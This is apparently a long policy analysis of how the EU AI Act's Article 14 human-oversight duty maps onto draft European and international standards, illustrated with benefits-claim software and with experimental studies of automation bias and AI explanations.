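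The best known of the group is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers management systems for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation that follows it must work out what competence its people need, make sure they have it and keep evidence of it. The accompanying guidance suggests having human reviewers with the authority to override the system. This resembles the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers under Article 26(2) more than the provider's duty under Article 14. An office can have its management system certified, but the certificate shows that it has a procedure for training caseworkers, not that they read the score correctly.

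ISO/IEC 12792, a transparency taxonomy, names and describes the information about an AI system that different groups may need, such as its purpose, data and limitations. The benefits office and the vendor could use it as a shared vocabulary when they negotiate the manual, which would make missing items easy to spot. It gives no guidance on how to write an item so that a caseworker will understand it.

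IEEE 7001, from the engineers' association IEEE, comes closest to addressing how much understanding is enough. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems on a scale from 0 to 5, separately for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At the lower levels, users get a manual with example scenarios, and then interactive training. At higher levels, they can ask the system why it just did something and what it would do in another situation. At the top level, the system adapts its explanations to what the user needs to know.

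On this scale, a benefits system would rank near the top if it let the caseworker ask "would you have flagged this claim if the letter had been dated a week earlier?" An office could write "level 3 for caseworkers" into a tender, which is much more exact than "properly understand". But the levels describe what the system offers, and a caseworker with ninety files to get through may never ask such questions.

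### Why an international standard is not enough

The presumption of conformity applies to European standards that were written at the Commission's request and that the Commission has cited. None of the five international standards meets both conditions, so a company that follows all of them still has to show that its system meets Article 14.

CEN and CENELEC can still adopt an international standard as a European one and offer it for citation, as they are doing with the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The request allows this only where the text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements. Adoption alone does not make a standard harmonised. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as a possible European standard, but ETUC points out that they do not intend it to become a harmonised one.

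The European Commission had already examined ISO/IEC 42001 and judged it unsuitable for Article 17, because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ from the Act's. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives. Suppose the software wrongly flags 490 proper claims and hardly any of the claimants complain. That may be a small risk to the vendor's objectives, but it is the main risk under the Act, so a company could manage its risks conscientiously under the ISO standard and never deal with those 490 people.

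International standards still have some legal use. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a company can use "other standards" as one way to approach a requirement, and an inspector would probably prefer IEEE 7001 to a method the company made up. The company must then explain which parts of Article 14 the standard covers and how it has dealt with the rest, which is work that Annex Z would have saved it.

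### Who gets to decide what overseers must understand?

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 about how harmonised standards are made. According to the European Commission's summary of the complaint, the group argues that the rule of law applies to this process because the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 judgment *James Elliott Construction*. Outsiders cannot find out whom the experts in JTC 21 work for, and the group believes a few large technology companies dominate the committee. The group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

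The objection is stronger for human oversight than for, say, the format of a log file, because how much a caseworker must understand affects how many sick people wrongly lose their income. Engineers have no special authority to decide how many such errors are acceptable.

In its defence, the Commission points to its control before, during and after drafting. It writes the request and decides whether to cite the result. A member state or the Parliament can then object formally, which may lead the Commission to withdraw the citation. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail of the technical requirements. The Commission also considers it reasonable for industry to play a central role, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the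 main users of standards.

Consumer, environmental, trade-union and small-business organisations have representatives who follow the work, and EU grants help pay for it. The small-business organisation convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The Commission cites a spring 2025 survey which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, with no guarantee that they are representative. The 75 per cent response rate is good, but "independents" is a loose category that could include consultants with industry clients, and the number of experts in each group does not show who writes the text. The Commission cannot check the experts' affiliations,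 because the committee's online platform lists each expert only under the national body that appointed them.

The paywall is a smaller problem than it used to be. Standards bodies sell their texts, and even the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 costs at least €74.40 from DIN. In March 2024, however, the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, so anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission for free. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only cited standards and would refuse access to drafting papers, because disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The public is therefore sure of free access only when it is too late to change the text. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, and the Greek standards body, for example, put the draft of EN 18286 online. But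 outsiders then have a few months to comment on a text that the committee has been discussing for years.

The Commission's reply is more convincing on legality than on legitimacy. It admits that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows EU procedure and meets the legal requirements. For Article 14, technical content and legal requirements are hard to separate, because whether a clause secures "proper" understanding is both a technical and a legal question. When the Commission decides whether to cite the standard on human oversight, it will in effect be deciding how much understanding is enough. It should publish its reasons, because the Parliament can hold the Commission to account, unlike the committee.

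The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since at least partly sided with the complaint. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she wants the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies. Publishing the experts' affiliations would be an obvious first step, since the argument about commercial interests concerns the texts and hardly applies to a list of employers.

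## How does the European draft standard map onto Article 14?

The Commission will decide how much understanding is enough on the basis of prEN 18229-3, *Human oversight*. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) The draft is the third part of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. Part 1, on logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), corresponds to Article 12 of the AI Act, Part 2, on transparency, to Article 13, and Part 3 to Article 14.

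### One draft becomes three

The series began as a single document. According to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice from a project that supports European standards experts, the working group circulated it for comment from 12 November to 10 December 2024. The group then split it into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. ETUC still described that arrangement in February 2026. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, showed a separate Part 3 on "transparency and human oversight". By July the three parts had their present titles, as listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

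Older guidance therefore points to the wrong document. AESIA's guide of December 2025 and *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineers' association, both name prEN 18229-1 as the coming standard on human oversight. That number now belongs to a 22-page document about logs. Similarly, an older reference to prEN 18229-2 may mean the draft on accuracy and robustness.

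Each part now has its own public enquiry, vote and Annex ZA, which lists the legal requirements the part covers. The Commission could therefore cite the part on logging while the part on oversight is still in dispute. But an overseer's understanding depends on both transparency and oversight, and developing those two texts separately can leave some of what the overseer needs out of both.

BSI, the British standards body and still a member of CEN, released Part 3 of the 18229 series for comment on 30 July 2026, according to its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German catalogue entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 August as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the enquiry. No result of the enquiry was public by early December. The working group has to answer the comments before a final vote, and nothing in the series has legal effect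 yet.

The catalogue entry in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date of Part 1, about a year after its enquiry began. If Part 3 takes as long, it would appear around the start of August 2027. The Commission cited the quality management standard, EN 18286, two and a half months after publication, so it might cite Part 3 in mid-October, about seven weeks before Article 14 starts to apply to the uses in Annex III. A failed vote or a long argument with the Commission would use up those weeks. Companies that sell benefits software will have to design their screens from the draft.

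### A standard for providers in every sector

Part 3 is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the office that employs the caseworker is not its main reader. BSI notes that Part 3 is "not specific to any particular sector". Its scope is also narrower than that of the earlier combined draft, which included "a method to contextualize" the general requirements for particular stakeholders, domains or applications, according to ISS's entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). The scope of Part 3 mentions no such method, which makes Raposo's worry about one text for hospitals, police and schools more pressing.

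DIN publishes the table of contents of Part 3 for free and sells the full draft from €105.20. The matches with Article 14 below are inferred from the clause titles in that table. The official matches are in the draft's Annex ZA, but if the Commission cites the standard, only the annex in the final version will count.

Clause 5, which sets out the oversight requirements, takes up about fourteen of the draft's 29 pages. Judging by its titles, the draft begins with the risks, moves on to the kinds of oversight that might control them, and then turns to the person overseeing the system, whom it calls the "designated person". It seems to deal with the variety of sectors by having each provider work out its own risks and choose its own measures. Clause 5.2.3, for instance, is called "Selection and documentation of measures".

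### Risks first

Clause 5.2 ties oversight to risk management, starting with the identification of *risk scenarios*. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the table of contents of the companion draft prEN 18228, lists a clause on risk scenarios, so the two drafts presumably share the term. For the benefits software, one scenario is that it misreads a handwritten date and flags a valid claim, and the claimant then misses a rent payment.

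Part 1 takes its definition of harm from the risk management draft. The definition includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected knows about it. If Part 3 uses the same definition, a provider cannot leave out claimants who never complain when assessing harm in such a scenario.

Clause 5.2.2, "Reaction timeframe", probably concerns how quickly someone must act to prevent the harm. Suppose the office pays on the last day of the month and a caseworker takes eight days to reach a flagged claim. She will review a claim flagged on the 10th before it is paid, but not one flagged on the 29th. A provider that writes "a caseworker reviews every flag" has named a measure but hasn't shown that the review happens before payment.

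Clause 5.2.4 covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", where no human can act in time. An example is an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes while the patient sleeps. A doctor can set a maximum dose beforehand and review the record in the morning, but cannot judge each adjustment as it happens.

This clause needs careful wording, because Article 14 contains no general exception for systems that are too fast to oversee. The phrase "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3 limits only the measures that the provider must build into the system. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, whatever its speed. The clause would be sound if it required the provider to compensate with preset limits and a way to stop the system, but it would fall short of the Act if it allowed the provider to record that intervention was infeasible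 without doing anything further.

A simpler option for the benefits office is to have the software release the payment if a review cannot take place before payday, and to do the review later. The office might have to reclaim some money, which is unpleasant, but an overpayment is easier to correct than an eviction. When a system defaults to the error that people can undo, the overseer has more time to review the case.

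Clause 5.2.5 is called "Overload and conflict". The two offices that use the same software on 10,000 claims show how overload can arise. At twelve minutes a flag, the 670 flags in the first office take 134 hours and the 1,350 flags in the second take 270. If 10,000 claims are a month's work, the first office needs roughly one full-time caseworker to review flags and the second almost two. The provider cannot know these totals, but it can state how many minutes a proper review takes so that each office can calculate its own. "Conflict" might mean two overseers who disagree, two alarms at once, or a caseworker who also has targets to meet.

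The next clause covers the review of oversight assignments. The update that lowers the software's specificity from 95 to 92 per cent shows why review is needed. The first office then has 964 flags, or 193 hours of work, so an assignment that was reasonable in March is impossible in April, although nobody has changed it.

### Three kinds of oversight

Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into three categories and gives them about four pages, more than any other subject in the draft.

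*Retrospective review* means that people examine results afterwards. A senior official could check a sample of last month's refusals and some claims the software did not flag. Reviewers have time to look properly and can see patterns, but the harm may already have happened. *Alert-triggered intervention* means that a person steps in when something needs attention, such as a message that the software could not read a letter. *Continuous monitoring* means that someone watches the system all the time, as when a person supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

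Each category calls for a different kind of understanding. A reviewer needs to know what normal results look like over months. A person who responds to alerts needs to know what triggers them and, above all, which faults do not. If an alert fires for 80 per cent of faults and the overseer deals correctly with 80 per cent of the alerts, they stop 64 per cent of faults. The other 36 per cent look like ordinary operation or like a case already dealt with. A person who monitors continuously needs to understand how the system works and be able to stay attentive.

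None of the three categories clearly covers the most familiar arrangement, in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, the categories are switches, while approval of each decision is a gate. If a flag counts as an alert, the caseworker's ordinary work of checking flagged claims is already alert-triggered oversight, and the provider has little more to do. But a flag is the system's normal output and is about a claim. An alert in the stricter sense would be about the system, for instance that the share of flagged claims has doubled since Monday. The definitions in Clause 3.4 may settle this. If they do not, many providers will count the flag as the alert, since that requires no extra work.

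A Spanish company that also followed AESIA's advice to have a person validate every action would have to decide where that validation fits in the draft's scheme.

### What a provider may leave to the office

On its own, Article 14(3) would let a provider leave all oversight to the deployer. Clause 5.4 of the draft standard appears to prevent this by attaching conditions to the measures that the deployer carries out, along with "limitations on residual risk" (the risk that remains after the other controls).

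This would be a real addition. It fits Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to reduce risks first through design, as far as technically feasible, and then through information and training. The risk management draft has a clause on the same "hierarchy of risk control".

How strict the limit is depends on how many wrong flags the caseworker is assumed to overturn. In the first office, 98 people face a wrongful refusal if she overturns 80 per cent of them, and 490 if she is tired and approves everything. A provider that calculates the residual risk from the first figure is assuming that a caseworker it does not know will catch most of the errors. The cautious approach would be to use the higher figure unless the provider has evidence of how real caseworkers perform with the product.

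Clause 5.4.3 covers notifications that the deployer implements. For example, the office might program its own case-handling software to warn the caseworker three days before a flagged claim misses its payment date. The provider would have to specify what signal the benefits software sends.

### The person at the screen

The clauses most relevant to the caseworker cover automation bias, help with interpreting output, and training material. They all begin on pages 21 and 22, and the next subject also begins on page 22, so together they cannot take up much more than a page and a half. The draft gives more space to remote biometric identification. The three clauses may set strict requirements, but they are too short to contain a detailed method.

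Clause 5.5.1 repeats the Act's phrase "awareness of automation bias". Clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", goes beyond Article 14, which mentions no test. This brings the draft closer to Laux and Ruschemeier's view that awareness measures have to work. Since the standard is addressed to providers, the test would presumably take place before the sale, on people like the future overseers. The title does not indicate how much bias would be too much, and half a page leaves little room for a threshold that suits both a hospital ward and a benefits office.

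Clause 5.6 covers the interpretation of outputs. The provider would help the designated person read the output (5.6.1) and would supply training material (5.6.2). For the caseworker, the help might be a note next to the score that 27 in 100 such flags turn out to be right in offices like hers. That note needs a figure from the office as well as from the provider, so a good clause would require the software to accept the office's figure. A company can ship training material and an auditor can inspect it, but the training remains the office's duty under Article 26.

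Clause 5.7 sets out what the intervention functions must do, and its titles follow the Act almost word for word. *Disregarding* a flag means deciding the claim from the file as if the flag were not there. *Overriding* it means replacing it with another result. *Reversing* it means undoing a result that has already had effects, so the withheld money is paid out. These differences matter to programmers, and a functional requirement with a test would reveal before the sale if the payment software ignores an override. The last function is the transition to a safe state.

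Article 14(4)(d) also requires that the overseer be able to decide "not to use" the system in a particular situation. Clause 5.7 has no subclause of that name, although the general one may cover it. Unlike the other three options, this one has to work before there is any output. A caseworker who knows that the software is useless for a rare illness should be able to take a claim for that illness out of the queue and handle it by hand. If the payment system only accepts claims that have passed through the software, she can disregard the result but cannot choose not to use the software.

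### Two reviewers for a face

Clause 5.8 is the part of the draft closest to the wording of the law, because Article 14(5) requires something specific, a double check for remote biometric identification. The draft has clauses on technically preventing the system from releasing unreviewed identifications, on the review process and interface, on the reviewers' independence and competence, and on documentation. Unlike the rest of Clause 5, Clause 5.8 plainly makes the release of an output depend on human review.

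Two reviewers catch more errors when they judge independently. If each wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one on average. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always goes along with it, both will still confirm ten. Hiding the first verdict is an easy remedy, but the same blurred photograph can still mislead both reviewers, so the true figure will usually lie between one and ten.

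This is also the only place where a clause title in Part 3 mentions the competence of the people who do the checking. For everyone else, competence probably appears in the instructions for use. In February, VDE expected the combined draft to require the instructions to state what competence the deployer's designated people need. That would give the benefits office a useful list when it chooses a caseworker, and it would let the provider write that list.

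### Article 14 beside the clauses

The table lists each part of Article 14 beside the clauses that seem to correspond to it. The matches for automation bias, the intervention functions and biometric identification are the safest, because the clause titles use the Act's terms. The matches for paragraphs 1 to 3 are looser.

| Article 14 | Clauses in Part 3 | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Effective oversight while the system is in use | 5.1 Objectives; 5.3 Measure categories | What "effective" means; whether review afterwards can be enough |
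| (2) Prevent or minimise risks | 5.1; 5.2.1 Risk scenarios | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| (3) Measures suited to risk, autonomy and context | 5.2.2 to 5.2.6; 5.3 | How to choose among the three categories |
| (3)(a) Measures built into the system | 5.2.3 Selection of measures; 5.7 Intervention functions | When building a measure in is technically feasible |
| (3)(b) Measures for the deployer | 5.4; 6.1 Instructions for use | Whether the limit on residual risk assumes a perfect overseer |
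| (4)(a) Understand capacities and limitations | No clause of that name; partly 5.6.2 Training material and 6.1 | Which limitations are relevant, and how well the overseer must know them |
| (4)(a) Monitor operation and detect anomalies | 5.3.3 Alerts; 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring; Part 1 | What normal operation looks like in a given office |
| (4)(b) Remain aware of automation bias | 5.5.1 Awareness; 5.5.2 Testing | How much bias is too much |
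| (4)(c) Interpret the output correctly | 5.6.1 Interpretation support; 5.6.2 | Whether the provider must explain individual outputs |
| (4)(d) Decide not to use the system | No clause of that name; perhaps 5.7.1 General | Whether a case can bypass the system altogether |
| (4)(d) Disregard, override, reverse | 5.7.2 to 5.7.4 | What to do about harm that a reversal cannot undo |
| (4)(e) Intervene or stop in a safe state | 5.7.5 Safe state transition; partly 5.3.3 | For whom the state has to be safe |
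| (5) Two people confirm a biometric match | 5.8 | When the exception for police and border forces applies |

Standards cannot settle all of the open points. Only EU or national law can determine when a second reviewer would be disproportionate. The acceptable level of risk is partly a matter for the draft standard on risk management, which includes criteria for it. DIN ran the German enquiry on that draft until 11 November.

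The last column also lists questions that a clause could settle, such as whether a case can bypass the system. The most important is what the overseer has to understand.

### Where understanding went

Point (4)(a) is the only ability in Article 14 that opens with "understand", and Part 3 has no clause named after it. The content of point (4)(a) seems to be spread over several places.

Part 2, on transparency, is the most likely place for the draft standard to cover a system's limitations. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the instructions for use required by Article 13 must describe the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of Part 2 in the same general terms as that of Part 3, with "transparency" in place of "human oversight". AESIA's own guide also treats point (4)(a)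 as a matter of transparency, referring readers to its transparency guide and the passage on Article 13(3)(b) and proposing no separate measure. The training material in Clause 5.6.2 could cover limitations too, although its heading is about interpreting outputs. Clause 6.1 covers what Part 3 itself adds to the instructions.

A good argument for this arrangement is that a system's weaknesses are the same whether a manual lists them for the office or for the caseworker, and two standards that each required a list would produce two lists. Describing the weaknesses once in Part 2, and having the training material explain them to the overseer, would avoid that duplication.

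However, this arrangement has a legal flaw. A reference to another standard may not count as covering an article, so Part 3 could not claim point (4)(a) in its Annex ZA if it only referred to Part 2 for that point. The annex of Part 2 might list only Article 13. A provider could then follow both standards and still have no presumption of conformity for the duty to enable understanding.

Moving the subject to the transparency standard also risks making the deployer the intended reader again. The caseworker would then get the information only if her employer passed it on.

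A third risk comes from how "transparency" is defined. VDE quotes an international report on software testing that defines it as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". Access to the code of the benefits software would be useless to the caseworker. Transparency would help with point (4)(a) only if Part 2 tied it to interpreting and using the output, as Article 13 does.

Even if the drafters get all of this right, the provider must still judge which limitations are relevant. The benefits software, for example, makes more mistakes with handwritten letters, had few rare illnesses in its training data, and reads only the first page of each document. A provider might include the first because it has an accuracy figure for it, leave out the second because it has none, and not think of the third as a limitation because the product was designed that way. But the caseworker could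 do something about the third most easily.

Part 3 could make this choice less arbitrary by building on clause 5.2.1, which, judging by its title, requires the identification of risk scenarios. One more sentence could require the provider to state, for each scenario that relies on a person, what that person must know to recognise it, and to include this in the training material. For the missed rent scenario, this would include the handwriting, the first-page limit and the payment date. An inspector could then compare the scenarios with the training material and see what was missing, which would provide the kind of objectively verifiable criterion the Commission asked for. The added sentence would still not specify how well the caseworker must know these things.

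### What the logs add

Part 1 helps with the second half of point (4)(a), which is about monitoring. The draft text requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and lists "monitoring the operation of the AI system by deployers" among the purposes the logs must serve. DIN's table of contents for Part 1 includes a clause, 5.5.6, on the events to log for this purpose.

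CEN's draft defines an *event* as any change of state or circumstances. Its examples include changes in the input, the accuracy of the system's predictions and the quality of the data. An expected change that fails to occur also counts. If employers' records normally arrive every Monday and one week they do not, the caseworker will see many claims flagged for missing data. She can find the reason in the log only if the system records the missed delivery as well as what did happen.

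The draft links the depth of logging to the possible harm. The provider must determine how far its system's functioning needs to be traceable and then answer a list of questions about each hazardous situation. The first is whether the harm is irreversible, in which case the logs must be kept at least until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A claimant who loses her home over a wrong refusal and finds a lawyer ten months later would need logs kept longer than the six-month minimum in Article 26. But the provider may treat the harm as only a delayed payment, which is reversible, and set a short retention period.

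However, Part 1 was not written mainly for overseers. Its note on traceability under Article 12 defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its approved version and intended purpose. A log that allows this may run to thousands of lines. To notice that flags have risen from 670 to 964, the caseworker needs to see each month's total next to the previous month's. Somebody has to produce that total from the log, and the clause on continuous monitoring in Part 3 is the natural place to require it.

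The logs may also omit what the overseer did. For biometric systems, Part 1 has a clause on recording the people involved in the review, as Article 12 requires, but no other clause title mentions what overseers do. If the benefits software records its flags but not caseworkers' decisions to clear them, the office cannot find out later that one caseworker overturns half the flags on handwritten letters and another overturns none. A provider that wants its customers to learn from such differences should log overrides even if the standard does not require it.

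## Does understanding the system make people better overseers?

The draft standard leaves open what an overseer has to understand. In experiments, researchers have given people different kinds of knowledge about an AI system and measured how well they dealt with its mistakes. General training in AI has not protected people from bad advice, and explanations of individual outputs have mostly not helped. Information about where a system fails has helped somewhat more, especially when shown beside the relevant case, but the gains are modest and depend on the task. Knowing the subject matter also seems to help, though less than one would hope.

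### Training in AI and knowledge of the subject

The closest evidence on what the benefits office could expect from sending its caseworker on a three-day AI course is a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (AI systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT) can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

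The doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the three cases with flawed advice would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, adds that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the bad advice.

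Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The doctors might have done even worse without it. But they were clearly still vulnerable after 20 hours of instruction, part of it on this problem.

Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gave a language model to some trained doctors and withheld it from others. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4 per cent and the rest 42.6 per cent. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, the scores were 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger gain in Pakistan is only weak evidence that training helps. Doctors without a model scored much lower there than in the 2024 trial, so the doctors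 or the cases must have differed a great deal.

A caseworker's knowledge of sickness benefit may protect her from an AI system's errors better than her knowledge of AI does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

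| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

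These figures cast doubt on the earlier example, in which the caseworker overturned 80 per cent of the wrong flags. If she caught only 45.5 per cent, 267 of the 490 people whom the software wrongly flagged in the first office would still face refusal, instead of 98. If she caught 19.8 per cent, 393 would. Reading a mammogram is a different task from comparing two dates on a form, so the percentages do not apply directly to her work.

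*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for people with relevant experience. When an AI mislabelled a tutoring question, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

### Explanations and a view of the workings

Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools, and one might expect an overseer who can see how a system reached a result to notice when the result is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on 3,800 people in four experiments. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula that added a set amount for each square foot, each bathroom and so on. Some could see the formula, while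 others saw only the price it produced.

People who saw a two-factor version of the formula were the best at predicting what price it would give, and they had gained a real, if simple, understanding of how it worked. But the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A repeat of the experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

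Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment, and two further experiments support this. In one, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts had in the first two experiments. In the other, a line of text pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared.

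In the benefits office, the caseworker could read the file and form her own view before the software shows her its score. This takes longer, and an office that bought the software to save time may not want to do it.

These results count against the value of mechanistic understanding for oversight, because the formula was far easier to grasp than any modern AI system and the mistake followed directly from something people could see on the screen. But the participants were laypeople pricing a few apartments, and an engineer investigating a fault would use the formula quite differently.

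Researchers have studied explanations of single outputs for longer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that nearly all the studies in their field that reported benefits from explanations used an AI much more accurate than people. Explanations brought people in those studies closer to the AI's level, but the AI would have done better alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested 1,626 people on tasks where people and the AI were about equally good.

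One task was to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was did better than either, at 89 per cent. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, the figure was 88 per cent. When one of the researchers picked the phrases to highlight, people did not do significantly better.

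The reason is that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. With beer reviews and law-school admission test questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. With book reviews, they helped people resist wrong answers, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most readers. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly changed people's threshold for overriding the AI rather than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

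More recent work, with newer systems and other displays, has mostly found the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice that was right in 75 per cent of trials. In one condition people accepted 67.8 per cent of the right advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. In another the figures were 77.4 and 35.4 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 0.3 and 0.4, close to the 0 that guessing would give and far below the imaginary caseworker's 2.1.

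Experience with AI did not reliably protect people from misleading explanations either. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled people without AI experience most often. When the AI wrongly contradicted their first answer, they gave in 73.3 per cent of the time. Bar charts misled experienced people most often, in 59 per cent of such cases. Experienced people were also slightly less willing to change their minds when the AI was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

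Explanations that people can check, such as citations, ought to work better, but people may also accept more wrong advice when it comes with a citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. When the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent without such a source. But physicians resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time with such a source, against 92 per cent without one.

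The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have thought it did because they already believed the answer. The figures therefore do not prove that the citations caused the change. They suggest that giving an overseer something to check is not enough if she doesn't check it carefully, or if a source can look supportive when it isn't.

### Knowing where the system fails

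Ability (a) in Article 14(4) is about knowing a system's capacities and limitations. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing its value, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images and telling bird species apart. In each task, a third worked alone. Another third saw an AI's answers and were told that it was 90 per cent accurate. The rest also saw a short note whenever a case was of a type that the AI handled badly, stating for instance that the model was 20 per cent accurate for such cases.

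The AI was simulated so that everyone encountered the same number of mistakes. It was wrong on one of 20 ordinary cases and seven of ten difficult ones. People given the AI and the notes did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and 8 on the birds. They did not do significantly better than people given the AI without the notes, but with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Nothing made a significant difference on the satellite images, because people were already right about 90 per cent of the time.

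The difficult cases show that a note is useful when people can find a better answer than the AI's by themselves. The simulated AI mixed up two kinds of woodpecker on four pictures out of five. People who saw only its answers did worse on these pictures than people working alone, and adding the note removed that harm. On the difficult hotel reviews, the note made no significant difference. People could hardly tell a fake review from a real one by themselves (they scored 56 per cent overall), so they had no better answer to use when the note warned that the AI was probably wrong.

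In principle, the number on the note was enough to get most answers right. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is right one time in five, the opposite answer is right four times in five. Few people seem to have reasoned like this. It would also be wrong for a caseworker to do so, because she would have to tell a claimant that she had approved or refused the claim only because the computer usually gets such claims wrong.

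Part of the overall gain came from cases without a warning note, where people relied more on the AI. This was sensible because the AI was 95 per cent accurate on those cases. In a real office, however, some cases without a note would involve failures that nobody has discovered yet, and the caseworker might take the missing note as reassurance.

Notes beside each case go further than Article 14 clearly requires. A provider is more likely to list the weaknesses in a manual or a course, and the caseworker then has to remember them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested this kind of advance teaching in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software wrote descriptions of the types of case in which people trusted an AI too much or too little, and participants studied these before they began. The lesson improved accuracy by 5.2 per cent when participants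 had to spot traffic lights in poor images. It had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, and showing people recommendations about when to rely on the AI, without the lesson, made their answers worse.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers may explain part of this. Participants had to work out for themselves where a simulated AI was weak, and only half described the weak areas correctly. That half then did significantly better. People evidently learn different things from using a system, which is a reason to tell them about its known weaknesses rather than leave them to find out.

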